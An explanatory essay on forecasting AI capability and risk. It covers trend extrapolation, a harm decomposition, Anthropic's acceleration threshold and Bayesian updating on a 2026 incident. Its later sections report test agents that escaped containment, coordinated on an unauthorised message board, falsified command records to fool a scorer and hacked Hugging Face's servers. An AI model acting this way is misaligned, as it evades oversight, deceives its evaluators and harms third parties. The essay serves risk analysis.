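In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small language models lacked and larger ones had, and which nobody could have predicted by extending the small models' scores. The next year Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. Suppose a test gives credit for a ten-digit answer only if every digit is right. As a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80%, 90% and 99%, its score goes from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 90%, so gradual improvement looks like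 a sudden jump. The jump can still matter in practice, because a person who needs the whole number can't use one with a wrong digit. Forecasters can often predict a gradual measure, such as accuracy per digit, and use it to work out when the practical score will jump.

### When the causes change

A trend continues only as long as its causes do. Suppose a company uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, and increases that amount tenfold each year while its total compute grows fourfold. Reinforcement learning's share rises to 2.5% after one year, 39% after four and 98% after five. After that, the compute used for it can grow only as fast as the total. A forecaster could predict this limit from how the company divides its compute, but not from the benchmark scores up to that point.

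*METR Time Horizons* expected the faster pace to end for this reason, but no slowdown had appeared by November 2026 on tasks with checkable answers. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, two years of doubling every 3.5 months would bring the horizon to about 1,400 hours, or eight months of full-time work. Doubling every seven months would bring it to 130 hours, or about three weeks. The horizon would therefore be about ten times higher after two years at the faster pace, and that gain would remain even if the pace later slowed.

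New causes can also make a trend steeper. If METR's chart had existed in March 2023, a line from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would have shown a doubling time of a little over seven months. Extending that line to November 2025 would have predicted a time horizon of 76 minutes. Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes, because developers had learned to train reasoning models. The forecast would have been too low by a factor of four, but still far better than a forecast of no change, since the horizon grew 91-fold in those 32 months.

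### The forecasting record

Expert panels have repeatedly underestimated AI performance on benchmarks. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions from professional forecasters. Their median forecast for the best score in June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 12.7%, but the actual best score was 50.3%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. One such miss could be bad luck, but several in the same direction suggest a bias.

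*AI 2027* has a more mixed record. In February 2026 its authors graded its predictions for 2025 and found that quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, at which a year's predicted progress takes about 18 months. By November, Lifland and colleagues had calculated that, if METR is right about Anthropic, AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The same month, Naam argued that the scenario overstated the length of real research tasks by a factor of more than 100.

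All three grades could be fair because they measure different things. Benchmark scores can lag while AI's effect on research runs ahead, and neither determines how long a task an agent can finish unaided. The February grade is the most straightforward because it compares the authors' published numbers with numbers anyone could look up. The November grade depends on METR's estimate and a further calculation, and Naam's compares task lengths timed in different ways. Only the November grade supports the view that the scenario was too cautious.

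Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, have also been too early. Soon after GPT-4 came out, the site's median forecast for the arrival of a "weakly general" AI was around 2026, but it later moved to a later date. To qualify, a single system must, among other things, pass a form of Turing test and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A developer could make rapid progress without ever building a system that meets all the criteria.

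A forecast date can move later even when forecasters haven't changed their minds about the pace of progress. Suppose they give an event a 13% chance each year, so that the median date is five years away. If a year passes without the event and they still think 13% is right, the median is again five years away, which is a year later than before. If the median moves later by much more than the time that has passed, that is better evidence that forecasters have changed their view.

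### When to trust an extrapolation

Relying on experts instead of a trend line can also go wrong. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) compared 640 behavioural scientists' forecasts of experimental results with the predictions of simple rules, such as "behavioral interventions have no effect". The scientists were never consistently better than the rules, and often did worse. The study did not concern AI, where predicting no change has been very inaccurate. The best simple rule will differ between fields, and in AI it has been hard to beat the prediction that the pace of progress will stay the same.

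METR's original report, published in March 2025, estimated that AI time horizons were doubling every seven months, but noted that they might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 60 minutes, the seven-month trend predicts about 3 hours for February 2026, and the faster range predicts 5 to 14 hours. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours. The recent trend was right even though it rested on only six models.

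A more detailed model does not always forecast better. The AI Futures Project now infers a speed-up from METR's report that its own elaborate model largely missed, and it reached no strong conclusion about why. METR tested different ways of fitting its curves on tasks left out of the fit. The version that gave every model the same slope predicted best, beating the official version, which gives each model its own slope. Extra parameters can make predictions worse by fitting noise in past data.

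Even if the trend stays exponential, uncertainty grows quickly as the forecast reaches further ahead. The table starts from a horizon of one working week in autumn 2026 and extends it at three rates: the fast recent pace, METR's fit since 2023 as Metavert reports it, and METR's original estimate.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 11 weeks | 116 weeks |
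| 129 days | 7 weeks | 50 weeks |
| 7 months | 3 weeks | 11 weeks |

The highest forecast is about three times the lowest after one year, and eleven times after two. A few rules follow from these cases:

- Count in doublings and take one step at a time, because guesses made in a single leap usually come out too low.
- Give the dates of the data behind the line, and repeat the forecast with a different starting date. If the answer changes a lot, report both.
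- Keep the yardstick fixed. When the tests change, recalculate the old scores or start a new series.
- Leave out the latest few models, forecast them from the rest, and use the size of the miss as a guide to the next one.
- Ask what has to keep growing for the trend to continue, and when money, chips or electricity will limit it.
- Use a second measure that is far from its own ceiling, especially when the first is close to saturation.
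- Write down in advance which result would count as a break in the trend. For a horizon that doubles every four months, a year in which it only doubles would be a clear one, and a single model that falls 20% below the line would not.

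## Why risk does not rise in step with capability

Harm from AI depends not only on capability but also on how many people use it, what they try to do with it, what it can access and how well its targets are protected. All of these other factors can change while capability scores barely move. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, that the acceleration of AI progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase." That would be true if the other factors stayed the same.

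### Four factors

A simple way to break down the harm to expect from an AI system in a year is

expected harm = *N* × *p* × *q* × *D*

*N* is exposure, measured here as the number of times people use the system. *p* is the chance that a use leads to a harmful attempt, either because a person misuses the system or because the system acts wrongly. *q* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and *D* is the damage if it does.

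Defences can reduce each factor. A developer can lower *N* by limiting who gets access, and lower *p* by training the model to refuse harmful requests and by screening what users ask for. Network owners can lower *q* by fixing flaws and watching for intruders, and lower *D* by keeping backups. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Uses, *N* | Harmful attempts, *p* | Success, *q* | Damage, *D* | Expected harm |
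|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 2% | $50 million | $10 million |
| Ten times as much use | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 2% | $50 million | $100 million |
| A gap in screening | 1 million | 5 in 100,000 | 2% | $50 million | $50 million |
| Access to more important systems | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 2% | $200 million | $40 million |
| A more capable model | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | $50 million | $50 million |
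| All four changes | 10 million | 5 in 100,000 | 10% | $200 million | $10 billion |

A capability index would rise only with the switch to a more capable model. The other three changes together multiply the harm by 200 without any change to the model.

Exposure can differ widely between versions of one model. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Mythos is available to vetted organisations through programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research.

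Defences can also weaken without anyone noticing. In August Anthropic published its regular assessment of the dangers of its models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that screens for dangerous content, then revised its earlier rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The risk had been higher than Anthropic believed for most of a year, and no benchmark of the models' abilities could have revealed this.

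The four factors also affect one another. If attacks succeed more often, more people will attempt them, so a rise in *q* tends to raise *p*. Companies give better models more work and wider access, which raises *N* and *D*. Because people respond in these ways, a modest gain in capability can increase the harm several times over.

The formula treats a certain loss of $10 million as equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 billion, although a society may recover easily from the first and not from the second. It also counts harm that would have happened anyway. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes with approval that the company's own Risk Report covers both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk, meaning the risk they add given that other companies' models exist. A model can have a high absolute risk but a low marginal one if anybody can get the same help elsewhere.

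### Tasks with many steps

Capability most directly affects *q*, and the effect can be very uneven. Suppose a task has 32 steps that must all succeed, and a model completes each step independently with probability *r*. It then completes the whole task with probability *r*³².

The last column of the table converts reliability into time, assuming that capability rises by 15 points a year (about the recent pace on Epoch AI's index) and that each point multiplies the odds of completing a step by e^0.2, as in the invented benchmark used earlier to compare scales.

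| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Time since 80% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | |
| 90% | 3% | 3 months |
| 95% | 19% | 6 months |
| 98% | 52% | 10 months |
| 99% | 72% | 13 months |
| 99.9% | 97% | 22 months |

Capability rises steadily. For the first three months the model can almost never complete the task, but seven months later it succeeds more often than not. As its reliability on each step rises from 90% to 99%, a test of single steps would show a gain of 9 percentage points, while the chance of completing the whole task rises 21-fold. After that, the chance of completing it can't rise much further. If harm occurs only when the last step succeeds, risk lags far behind capability at first and then overtakes it within months.

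The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Within months, the best models went from finishing about half of the attack to completing it. This jump is consistent with the table, but the steps of a real attack are not independent, and several factors can change the result.

If an agent succeeds at each step 90% of the time, giving it a second independent try at any step it fails raises its reliability per step to 99% and its chance of completing the task from 3% to 72%. A developer could do this by improving the software around the model or letting it run for longer, without training a new model.

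Steps also differ in difficulty. On a 32-step task, a model that is 99.9% reliable on each of 31 steps and 20% reliable on the other has a 19% chance of finishing, the same as a model that is 95% reliable on every step. But the first model needs only one new skill to reach nearly 100%. If all the steps were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, a model that got halfway on average would finish about a fifth of its attempts. So a model that keeps getting halfway and never finishes is probably stuck at one obstacle, and its average progress is a poor guide to how soon it will get past that obstacle.

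The chance of detection also compounds with each step of an attack, which helps the defender. If a defender has a 10% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step, a model with 99% reliability per step completes about 2.5% of its attempts instead of 72%. This suggests that moderately good monitoring at every step can protect a network better than one strong barrier at the entrance. The institute's simulated network had no active defenders, so completing it does not show that a model could do the same to a well-guarded company.

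### Where risk lags behind

Biology is the best-known case of high scores with little measured effect. Models do well on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but in a randomised trial of 153 novices, those with access to AI did not do significantly better at practical laboratory work, possibly because advice improves only some of the steps. If a procedure includes five manual steps that a beginner gets right half the time each, the beginner will complete it at most about 3% of the time, however good the advice on everything else.

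The result is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If half of the 153 people had AI, and it doubled their chance of completing a difficult procedure from 5% to 10%, a trial of that size would fail to find a significant difference about four times in five. The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent biologists, but it did not test newer models or people who already have laboratory training, for whom the manual steps would be less of an obstacle.

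Restricting access to a model delays risk by keeping exposure low, but only until someone else offers a similar model. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. In his November essay, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Theft could end the delay sooner, since a company cannot recall a stolen copy of a model.

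Defenders can use the months they gain, because the skill that finds a flaw for an attacker also finds it for the software's owner. Whether this keeps risk level depends on how long the owner then takes to fix it. Let attackers find a given flaw at a rate *a* and defenders at a rate *d*, and let a fix take a time *T* to install. If both searches are equally likely to succeed at any moment, the chance that attackers find the flaw before the fix is in place is

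1 − (*d*/(*a* + *d*)) × e^(−*aT*)

Suppose attackers take a year on average to find a flaw, defenders take four months, and installing the fix takes another three months. Attackers find the flaw before the fix is installed 42% of the time. If AI makes both sides search twice as fast, that rises to 55%, and at four times the speed it reaches 72%, even though their relative search speeds haven't changed. If fixes were installed instantly, it would be 25% at every speed. Equal access to better models therefore favours attackers when fixes are slow to install, and a head start helps defenders most if they use it to install fixes.

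### How long defences take

The argument for buying time rests on this difference between the steps that AI speeds up and those it doesn't. OpenAI's ratings give a rough idea of how fast capability can move between levels of danger. Under the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a "High" capability could greatly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a "Critical" one could open a new kind of route. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, and rated GPT-6 Astra Critical about seven months later, in September.

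This is one interval, based on one company's own judgements, and the two levels are not on a scale with equal steps. If the February model was some way below High, the interval was shorter. But even seven months is short compared with the time needed to put in place most of the defences that such levels are supposed to prompt.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber rating goes from High to Critical | About 7 months |
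| Anthropic overlooks a gap in its screening | 11 months |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | About 4 months |
| METR publishes its check of where Anthropic stood on 15 July | 16 weeks |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | At least 6 weeks |
| The EU's AI Act goes from proposal (April 2021) to entry into force (August 2024) | 40 months |

Anthropic also warned investors in a filing on 2 November that AI could speed up the company's model development so much that it could not develop, test and introduce safety measures fast enough, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

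Suppose gains in capability alone would double the expected harm every seven months, while better defences alone would halve it every twelve. Over a year, capability multiplies the harm by 3.3 and defences divide it by 2, so it grows by a factor of about 1.6. If capability then advances twice as fast while defences keep improving at the same rate, the yearly factor becomes 5.4. Defences that halved the harm every three and a half months would keep it level even at the faster pace. The same acceleration in capability can therefore come with rising, steady or falling risk, depending on how fast defences improve, which hardly anyone measures.

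### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

Most safety thresholds concern what a model can do. Anthropic also has one for how fast its models improve, which makes sense if the main danger is that defences fall behind. The idea dates from at least March 2025, when the company said it would add security protections if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or make scaling accelerate too quickly, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

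Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the policy's threshold. One is for a single model to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is the doubled pace of progress described earlier, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic can count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed, but the trend must also seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

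The conditions on what causes a speedup and whether it continues distinguish a feedback loop from a temporary boost. A company that doubled its pace by buying chips would not meet them, but its safety staff would have just as little time to respond.

The company's position changed several times in 2026:

| Date | Assessment |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from automated research very low |
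| 14 August | Anthropic rates the risk low and puts the acceleration below a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" the threshold and has missed an acceleration before |
| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 9 November | Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
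| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

METR had already criticised the February assessment. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. It found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the company had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could fully automate research, the situation the threshold now covers.

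By August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic was also less confident in the low rating than before, according to ai.rud.is, because models had begun to score near the maximum on the company's best tests of research tasks.

METR's review of the August assessment accepted that the risk was low but concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. The review's figure of 1.97, from the private version, fell just short of a doubling. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July. The risk can be low even if the company has plausibly crossed the threshold, because the risk rating concerns the harm that existing models might do,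 after allowing for exposure and defences, while the threshold concerns how soon much more capable models might follow.

The statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible for a similar reason. The first concerned one model. In the second, an amendment to its share prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it based its determination "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The policy allows this, and it is sensible because a faster pace shows up in scores only after the research that caused it. If the pace doubled and a company waited a year to confirm it, the company would make two years' worth of progress at the old pace in the meantime.

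When a company treats a threshold as met because of what it expects, outsiders have a harder time checking the claim. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The material it redacted from METR's assessment included its forecasts for future models, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. A company also has other reasons to make such statements in a prospectus, since warning of a risk protects it if shareholders later sue and claiming rapid progress may attract investors. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic takes the acceleration seriously, but it adds little to METR's evidence about how large the acceleration is.

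Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. Its earlier policy was to stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain of safety. The company dropped that pledge in February, and an executive argued that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

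The current policy calls for stronger defences instead. Anthropic plans to record all critical activity in its AI development and use AI to search the records for threats from people and AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug bounty combined. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that the company meant to have taken serious steps on security and monitoring by the time it reached the threshold. In the filing of 10 November, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having reached it.

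The measures that do affect pace, the six-week delay and the 14-day wait, came separately on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the company had pushed back full internal use of a frontier model, which reduces exposure inside the company. techtrenches.dev objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the delayed training run, and that the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. The 14-day wait does not apply to work on safety, security and alignment, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify for the exemption.

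## What a single incident should change

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, some of them broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. One incident like this can settle whether such a break-in is possible. It is weaker evidence about how often break-ins like this happen, and very weak evidence that they are becoming more frequent.

### How far a belief should move

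Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the incident is if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a company's containment (the measures that keep agents inside a test) is weak. If the probability of an escape in a given year is 20% under weak containment and 1% under strong containment, the ratio is 20. After an escape, multiplying the original odds by 20 gives odds of 5 to 1, or 83%.

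| Belief in weak containment beforehand | After an incident 2 times likelier if it is weak | 5 times likelier | 20 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 51% |
| 20% | 33% | 56% | 83% |
| 50% | 67% | 83% | 95% |
| 80% | 89% | 95% | 99% |

Two people who start at 20% can therefore disagree after the same incident because they use different ratios. Someone who thinks agents would escape from strong containment one year in ten uses a ratio of 2 and ends at 33%, but has no reason to be calmer, since they think even strong containment fails often.

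A large change in belief can also produce a small change in a forecast. In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines being evenly split between a theory that lab leaks cause a pandemic in 33% of decades and a theory that they do so in 10%. One such pandemic would raise his belief in the first theory from 50% to about 76%, but would raise his forecast for the next decade only from about 21% to 27.5%. Alexander argues that anyone who would ban dangerous research at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% too. He accepts larger changes when an event seemed almost impossible beforehand, or when it exposes a flaw in the model behind the forecast.

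### Frequency and pace

A simple model of frequency treats a person's starting estimate as if it came from *a* past incidents in *b* years, which statisticians write as Gamma(*a*, *b*). After *n* more incidents in *T* years, the new estimate is

(*a* + *n*)/(*b* + *T*)

Two people can both expect 0.5 incidents a year and still react very differently to the next half-year.

| Starting estimate | Incidents a year expected beforehand | After one incident in half a year | After none in half a year |
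|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely held, Gamma(1, 2) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Firmly held, Gamma(20, 40) | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Nobody has 40 years of experience with AI agents, so the loose estimate is more reasonable. But the model assumes a constant rate, so we can't use it to tell whether incidents are becoming more common.

Suppose incidents used to happen twice a year, and someone gives even odds that the rate has risen to three a year. If incidents occur independently, we can calculate from each rate how often a given record of incidents should appear.

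| What happens next | Probability at 2 a year | Probability at 3 a year | Belief in the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one incident within a month | 15% | 22% | 59% |
| Exactly one in a year | 27% | 15% | 36% |
| Exactly five in a year | 4% | 10% | 74% |

An incident within a month is weak evidence of acceleration, because it is nearly as likely at the old rate. If no other incident follows that year, the full record supports the old rate. Even a second year with five incidents would raise belief in the higher rate to only 89%.

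### The attack on Hugging Face

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining the attack for METR (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The company had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. Some had impossible tasks and looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents ended up sharing an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

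Most of the attackers were trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They already had the answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they got them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had seen parts of this behaviour earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but Axios writes that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the security team repaired the affected service, which also wiped the message board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the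 agents had built another board.

The attack shows that agents can escape a test and break into another company without anyone telling them to. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes people who dismissed it as a marketing stunt. For that to be true, the victim would have had to take part in the deception, and independent researchers would have had to miss it after reading over a thousand of the agents' transcripts. If this evidence is a thousand times more likely with a real attack than with a fake one, even someone who had given such an attack a 1% chance should now be 91% confident that it happened.

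But the attack doesn't show that a model can escape with a copy of itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, kept running on OpenAI's computers. The agents did later gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and METR's investigation did not cover that period.

OpenAI's report is also better evidence about containment than the attack alone. OpenAI normally monitors the written reasoning of many of its models, but did not do so in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A reader who accepts this account can conclude without a likelihood ratio that containment was weak in that test, but still needs one to judge OpenAI's other systems or another company's.

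How often such incidents happen depends heavily on the conditions. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' capabilities, and the main model was an internal one that rarely gave up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In later tests, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But if ordinary use involved a hundred times as many comparable runs, the expected number of incidents would be about the same.

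The 700 attackers also count as one incident. They shared tools and talked one another into taking part, so their decisions were not independent. One agent recognised that it should not harm a real system, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. Some agents found the board and refused to join.

The best evidence on pace comes from the months before the attack. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that agents probed the limits of their environment and shared information without permission more often as training went on. Training sometimes rewarded this behavior. This is only one run, but it provides a rate over time, which a single attack cannot.

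### Who changed their minds

Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that much of what she found surprised her. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* summarises her post. There were more agents and message boards than she had known about. Some agents ended their own runs early to get information for the group, and others falsified records of the commands they had run. She wrote that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", starting with a takeover of the AI company. She also expected that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside such a company.

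Her surprise is a good reason to revise beliefs about how agents behave when they cooperate. The forecast is a weaker reason, because it extrapolates from the simpler cheating of six months earlier to this attack, and nobody has a way to measure how far apart the two are. It does usefully give a date, roughly the end of February 2027. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They falsified records mainly to fool the scorer, although the same methods would also mislead a human reader.

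In November, Cotra called METR's findings on acceleration at Anthropic a much bigger reason to revise beliefs about AI risk than the attack. Mother Jones describes those findings as the most influential new evidence behind that month's more urgent warnings. The findings should also count for more than the attack in beliefs about the pace of AI progress, because METR compared a year of scores with earlier years, while the attack was a single event.

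Alexander hardly changed his view. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, he lists the mitigating factors, including that the test was about hacking and that the usual guardrails were off. He still considers the attack a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers did not intend, but he had expected such a case. Someone who already gave such an event a 95% chance can raise that estimate by at most 5 percentage points when it happens.

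Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called the incident the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, found this odd because Altman knew the literature that predicted such events. Altman's estimate of the risk may have changed less than his feelings about it.

Alexander also reports the economist Tyler Cowen's view that the limited damage was reassuring, but rejects it, comparing it to taking comfort from a mild first symptom of cancer. Mild damage is still some evidence of lower risk. If 90% of such incidents would be mild on one theory and 50% on another, and the two theories seemed equally likely beforehand, a mild incident raises the probability of the first theory to 64%. That is a small change based on one case, and the incident is weaker evidence about future agents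 with better skills and wider access.

Buck Shlegeris warned people who worry about AI against claiming too much. He suspected that some of the models had received no alignment training. In that case, the attack would have been about equally likely whether or not such training works, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (Hanania, 2026) compares tests like OpenAI's to crash tests of cars without seatbelts or airbags. The comparison is a fair warning against judging ordinary use by such tests. But OpenAI had meant the test to stay contained, and the attack harmed a third party.

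Some early accounts of the incident were later corrected or contradicted. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, first reported that the agents wanted an answer key, then corrected this after METR's report. Alexander guessed that the unreleased model was GPT-6, but OpenAI said it was a research prototype that it never planned to release. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists further corrections by the companies involved and argues that dated corrections are a sign of good reporting. In the first weeks after an incident, it makes sense to update on facts that several parties confirm and to treat conclusions about motive as tentative.

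### When several companies report incidents

Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Incidents at three companies in one summer seem like much stronger evidence than an incident at one. If the three were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 20, together they would multiply the odds of weak containment across the industry by 8,000, raising a 20% belief to 99.95%.

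Incidents at different companies are not independent, because companies train agents in similar ways, use some of the same benchmarks and outside testers, and switch off similar safeguards to measure dangerous skills. According to Platformer, the UK AI Security Institute found that every model in one of its studies of hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. Suppose one company has had an incident and, because companies share a faulty kind of test, each of two others then has an 80% chance of one if containment is weak across the industry and a 60% chance if it is strong. Each extra incident is then only 1.33 times as likely under weak containment as under strong, and the two together raise the probability that containment is weak from 83% to 90%.

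The shared cause matters because if one kind of test can fail at several companies, a fix at one does little for the rest. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that no company had a robust solution and that the right response was "to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us."

The timing of disclosures can also create a false trend. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's cases came from misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, after OpenAI had disclosed its own. A chart by disclosure date would show a burst of incidents in late July, even though they occurred over several months.

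A first disclosure makes others more likely. Companies search their old records, journalists ask questions, and admitting a similar failure is easier once a rival has done so. OpenAI's review found a few more cases in which its models had used exposed passwords or keys to enter accounts on other services. The number of agents in use also grows. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
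|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 10 million | 30 million |
| Incidents per million runs | 1 | 0.5 |
| Incidents | 10 | 15 |
| Share that becomes public | 20% | 60% |
| Public incidents | 2 | 9 |

Publicly reported incidents rise 4.5 times, although actual incidents rise by 50% and each run is half as likely to cause one. The 50% rise is the right figure for estimating total harm, and the fall per run is the right one for judging whether agents are becoming safer, but the public count measures neither.

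Incident databases inherit these problems and can also count the same incident twice. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that builds its entries from news articles. It lists one attack both as *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), which dates the attack to 11–13 July, and as *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), which is dated 22 July. Someone who held the earlier, loosely held estimate of 0.5 incidents a year would raise it to 1.2 after counting both entries, but only to 0.8 after counting the attack once.

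### Alarm from a vivid story

People judge an event more likely when they can easily recall an example, and the attack supplied memorable examples, such as agents that called themselves a swarm. Gwern argues in *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* that news can mislead even when every story is true, because it selects extreme events instead of averages. If agents carry out a billion runs a year and one in 100 million produces something startling, readers would see ten such stories a year and never hear about the other runs.

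Fear also spreads for reasons unrelated to new evidence. Interconnects' *One resignation turned the embers* describes how the attack and other AI news that year had made people outside the industry more prone to worry, so one researcher's resignation set off a much larger reaction than earlier warnings had. Alexander thinks such moments can be useful even if informed people learn little from the event, because everyone sees that others are now paying attention, which makes it easier to act together. That can justify pushing for a law the week after an incident, but not raising one's estimate of the risk.

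An accident can also make the next one less likely, because people respond to it. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) found that the rate of costly nuclear power accidents per reactor dropped significantly after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The timing doesn't prove that Chernobyl caused the drop, but it would have been wrong to assume after Chernobyl that accidents were becoming more common.

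In the same study, the cost of a typical nuclear accident fell by a factor of about 3.5 after Three Mile Island in 1979, while the worst accidents became far more expensive. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 accidents combined. Ordinary accidents can therefore become less frequent while the risk of a huge one remains serious. The researchers could also calculate accidents per operating reactor, but nobody outside the AI companies has the equivalent figure for the number of agents in use.

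### Dismissal as a misconfiguration

The opposite mistake is to fix the faulty setting and treat the matter as closed. A misconfiguration can explain how an agent got out of a test, but not why it then broke into a real system. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

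Misconfigurations also occur at some rate. Suppose one test set-up in 500 contains an error that would let agents out, and agents exploit one in four of these errors. A company that runs 4,000 set-ups a year should expect two incidents. If it fixes each error only after an incident, it should expect about two more the next year, in different set-ups. To have fewer incidents, it has to make fewer errors, catch them sooner or train agents not to exploit them.

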